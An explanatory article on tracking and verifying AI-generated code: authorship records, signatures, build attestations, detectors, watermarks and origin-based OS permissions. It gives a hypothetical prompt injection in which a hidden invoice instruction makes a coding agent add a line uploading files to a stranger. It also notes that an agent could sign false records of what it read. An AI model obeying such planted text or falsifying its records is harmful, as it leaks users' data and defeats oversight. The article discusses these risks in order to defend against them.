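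In 2025 QEMU, a program that supplies virtual devices to virtual machines, banned contributions of code written by language models. The policy its developers proposed that June required contributors who wanted an exception to show that the licence and copyright status of the tool's output was clear. In May 2026 Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban, arguing that it had been easy to maintain while models rarely produced usable code.

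Other developers want more detailed records instead of a ban. Agent Trace, a format that the coding company Cursor published in January 2026, can attribute a range of lines to a person, a model or a mix of the two, and name the model. The coding agent writes the record as it edits, so nobody has to remember to add a tag. If Alice asked a model for the invoice script and then rewrote its currency conversion, the record could mark lines 1 to 40 as the model's and lines 41 to 60 as mixed.

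Line numbers are a weak guide to authorship, however. They change when someone inserts a line above, so the format can also store a digest of each range, but reformatting changes the digest too. A person may also design a function that a model types out, or retype a model's answer by hand. Another message in the kernel debate raises the question of where help becomes worth declaring. Its scale starts with two patches that could contain identical lines, one made entirely from a single prompt and the other generated and then carefully reviewed by its author.

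Some tools keep such records in Git's notes, which are separate from the code. This avoids cluttering the history, but Git doesn't copy notes to other computers by default, so a colleague who downloads the project may get the code without the records.

### How a code signature works

A signature protects a record from undetected changes. It uses a pair of mathematically related keys, a private key that the publisher keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. If Alice signs the invoice script, the process is as follows:

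1. Alice's computer calculates the script's digest, the number that changes if the contents change.
2. It combines the digest with Alice's private key to produce the signature, and she sends the signature with the script.
3. Her colleague's computer calculates the digest of the file it received.
4. It uses Alice's public key to check that the signature matches this digest. If someone has altered even one character, the check fails.

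The colleague also needs to know that the public key is Alice's. A certificate shows this. It is a statement that the key belongs to a certain person or company, signed by an organisation the colleague's computer already trusts.

A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since. It doesn't show how the signer made the file. Many programs are no longer in the form their programmers wrote, because a build service may compile the source and add packages before anyone signs the result. An attacker who controls that service can add harmful code to a program even if its source contains none.

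### How a build attestation works

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a program was made. The in-toto project defines a format for the statement. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, sets out what the statement should contain and how well the build service must protect it. With Sigstore, the signer doesn't need to keep a private key for years. The registries npm and PyPI accept such attestations.

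Suppose Alice publishes the invoice script as a package through a hosted build service:

1. The service fetches one exact version of the source and builds the package.
2. It writes an in-toto statement containing the package's digest, the version of the source, the build instructions and the service's own identity. It may also list the other packages it used.
3. It creates a new pair of keys and proves its identity to Sigstore, which issues a certificate for the public key that is valid for about ten minutes.
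4. It signs the statement and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore adds a record of the signature and its time to a public log. Anyone can check the log for signatures made in their name, and the log's design makes it possible to detect if somebody removes an entry.
6. The colleague's computer checks the digest, the signature, the certificate and the time in the log. It then checks that the source and the build service are the ones it expected.

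The last check is easy to forget. An attacker can obtain a valid attestation for a package built from the attacker's own source, so accepting any valid attestation provides little protection.

SLSA's build levels describe how hard it is to forge the statement. At level 1, a statement exists but may be easy to fake. At level 2, a hosted service generates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the commands a build runs. This matters for generated code because a build may run commands that a model wrote, and those commands must not be able to sign a false statement about the build.

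### A valid signature on a harmful program

Suppose one of the sample invoices contained a hidden instruction, and the agent followed it by adding a line that uploads the whole invoice folder to a stranger. Alice tests the totals, doesn't notice the line and publishes the script through the build service.

Every check succeeds because the package comes from Alice's project, the service built it from the recorded source, and nobody has altered it since. But the checks don't test what the script does when it runs. The harmful line was already in the source, so her colleague receives it in a validly signed package.

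In 2020 the company SolarWinds distributed updates to its human-written software with a valid company signature after attackers had tampered with its build process. Up to 18,000 customers installed them. A build attestation is meant to make such tampering harder, but it wouldn't have helped if the attackers had put their code into the source itself.

The signature still helps Alice's colleague by preventing someone from substituting a different script on the way and by identifying whom to ask about the upload.

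### What an attestation for generated code would hold

A build attestation takes the source code as given. For code from a model, much of what matters happens earlier, when the agent reads files and chooses what to write. The in-toto format allows new kinds of statement, so a coding agent could produce one for this earlier step. The table sketches what that statement might contain for the invoice script.

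| Entry | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The script's digest | Any later edit needs a new statement |
| Model | The exact model version and its settings | The supplier may change or withdraw the model |
| Request | Alice's prompts | They may contain private or confidential details |
| Material read | Digests of three invoices, and the web pages the agent opened | The list itself can reveal customers or unreleased work |
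| Tools | The agent program, its extensions and every command it ran | Commands and their output can contain passwords |
| Human changes | The lines Alice rewrote | An agent doesn't see edits made in other programs |

The list of material the agent read would be useful after an attack. If Alice discovered that an invoice contained a hidden instruction, she could search for every program an agent had written after reading it. She couldn't do this with a tag that named only the model.

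Alice might not want to publish all this with the script. She can store digests in place of the prompts and invoices, which hides most of the contents and still lets her prove later what a prompt was by revealing it. A digest gives short or predictable text little protection, because anyone can calculate the digests of likely guesses and compare them. Adding a long random number to the text before calculating the digest prevents this, provided Alice keeps the number secret until she needs it for a proof.

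Repeatability is harder to achieve. A second service can check a repeatable build by running it again, but running a model again may produce a different script. The supplier might store the random choices from the first run, but small differences in how its computers do the arithmetic can still change the output. Once the supplier withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run. A reader of the attestation therefore has to trust whoever signed it.

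An agent that controls its own sandbox could sign a false list of what it had read, so the signing key should be kept outside the sandbox, where a trusted program records the agent's requests. The model's supplier could separately sign the text it sent back. That signature would be good evidence that the supplier's model produced the text, but not that Alice left it unchanged.

No signature can prove that a person wrote the code without a model. Alice could read a model's answer on her phone and type it into her editor. A record can therefore confirm that a model took part, but the lack of a record is very little evidence that no model did.

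### Detecting generated code without a declaration

If authors don't declare generated code, a detector might still identify it. One approach is to use a classifier, a model trained on examples of code by people and by models. Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code*, found that existing detectors performed poorly and did not generalise well. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100. This score combines the share of generated programs a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct.

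Detectors can score higher when the test data resembles the training data. Orel, Azizov and Nakov (2025) report F1 scores above 98 in *CoDet-M4*, which covers several languages and models. But in *Droid* (2025), Orel, Paul and colleagues collected over a million samples from 43 models and found that detectors trained on narrower data performed poorly on unfamiliar languages and kinds of program. Most were also easy to fool by prompting or training a model to write more like a person. Training detectors on some of this disguised code helped, at least against the same disguises.

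The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common generated code is. Suppose a detector flags 90% of generated files and 5% of the others. If a share p of all files is generated, the chance that a flagged file is generated is 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)). This is about 95% when half the files are generated, but only about 67% when a tenth are, so one flag in three would be wrong.

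A classifier's errors matter less for estimates about large groups, because researchers can measure and correct for them. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) used a classifier in *Who is using AI to code?* to estimate that models wrote about 30% of new Python functions by US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. Such an estimate can be useful even though the same classifier would be a poor basis for restricting one person's program.

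The other approach is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the supplier builds into the output. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes code) divide the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model slightly favours green ones. About half the tokens in ordinary code should be green. For a program of T tokens with g green ones, the detector calculates z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4), which measures how far the green count exceeds the number expected by chance.

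If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 4.2, and chance alone would produce such a result about once in 90,000 programs. In code, though, the language's rules or an earlier name often leave the model little choice of next token. Suppose 100 of the 200 tokens are fixed, 50 of them are green by chance, and the model makes 65 of the other 100 green. Then z is only 2.1, and about one ordinary program in 60 would score as high. SWEET, a scheme from 2024, counts only the tokens where the model had a real choice. In this example, that raises z to 3 and reduces false alarms to about one in 740.

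Editing weakens the pattern further. Renaming a variable changes its tokens and also which tokens count as green just after it. In *Disappearing Ink* (2025), Gehao Zhang and colleagues tested three watermarks against obfuscators, programs that rewrite code without changing what it does. Afterwards, the detectors did barely better than a coin toss at distinguishing watermarked from ordinary code. Obfuscators are widely available, so removing a watermark takes no special skill. People who run an open model themselves can also leave the watermark out.

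### Should an operating system act on the label?

An operating system could read a label such as "written by a model" and give the program less access. The argument for this is that risk differs by origin. For example, models tend to invent package names, so the system could check a script's packages more carefully if the label said a model wrote it.

Labels also help people trace a fault. If a supplier discovered that one version of its model often left out a login check, customers could find the programs containing code from that version and review them. This works only if the label names the version, which "Assisted-by: LLM" did not.

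The kernel project's experience suggests that such a rule would penalize honest users. If Alice labels her script and loses access to half her files, while a colleague who deletes the label keeps full access, she will soon start deleting labels too. An attacker would never add one. The system would then apply its strictest limits to people who were open about their tools, and unlabeled programs could well be more dangerous on average than labeled ones.

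A rule that sets a program's access by its label fails however it treats missing labels. People have a reason to remove labels if unlabelled programs get more access, but if unlabelled programs get the same limits as generated code, the label no longer affects access. No proof of human authorship exists that the system could require before relaxing the limits.

Many programs now mix lines written by people with lines written by models, which makes a label of origin harder to enforce. All the lines run in one process with the same authority, and the kernel checks the requests of the whole process, so it cannot apply a label to lines 1 to 40 alone. The system would have to treat a long program as generated because of one suggested line, or choose an arbitrary percentage of generated lines as the threshold.

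The alternative is to confine all new code, whoever wrote it. A new program would start with access only to what it needs for its task, and a signature or a familiar publisher would not by itself remove the limits. Android already confines every app, however it was written. The same policy on a desktop would cover Alice's hand-written scripts as well as programs from strangers who don't say what tools they used.

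This would be more disruptive than a rule for generated code alone. Many desktop programs are built to open any file the user can open, and a programmer who writes ten short scripts a day won't want to choose which folders each one can access. Limiting scripts to the current project by default would avoid most of these choices. Existing programs could keep their present access until someone adapts them, though that would leave a large gap in protection for years.

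The system could still store a program's origin without using it to decide what the program can access. If a supplier reported a fault in one model version, Alice could search for the programs written by that version. Gaps in the records would make her search slower and less complete, but wouldn't give any program more access to her files.
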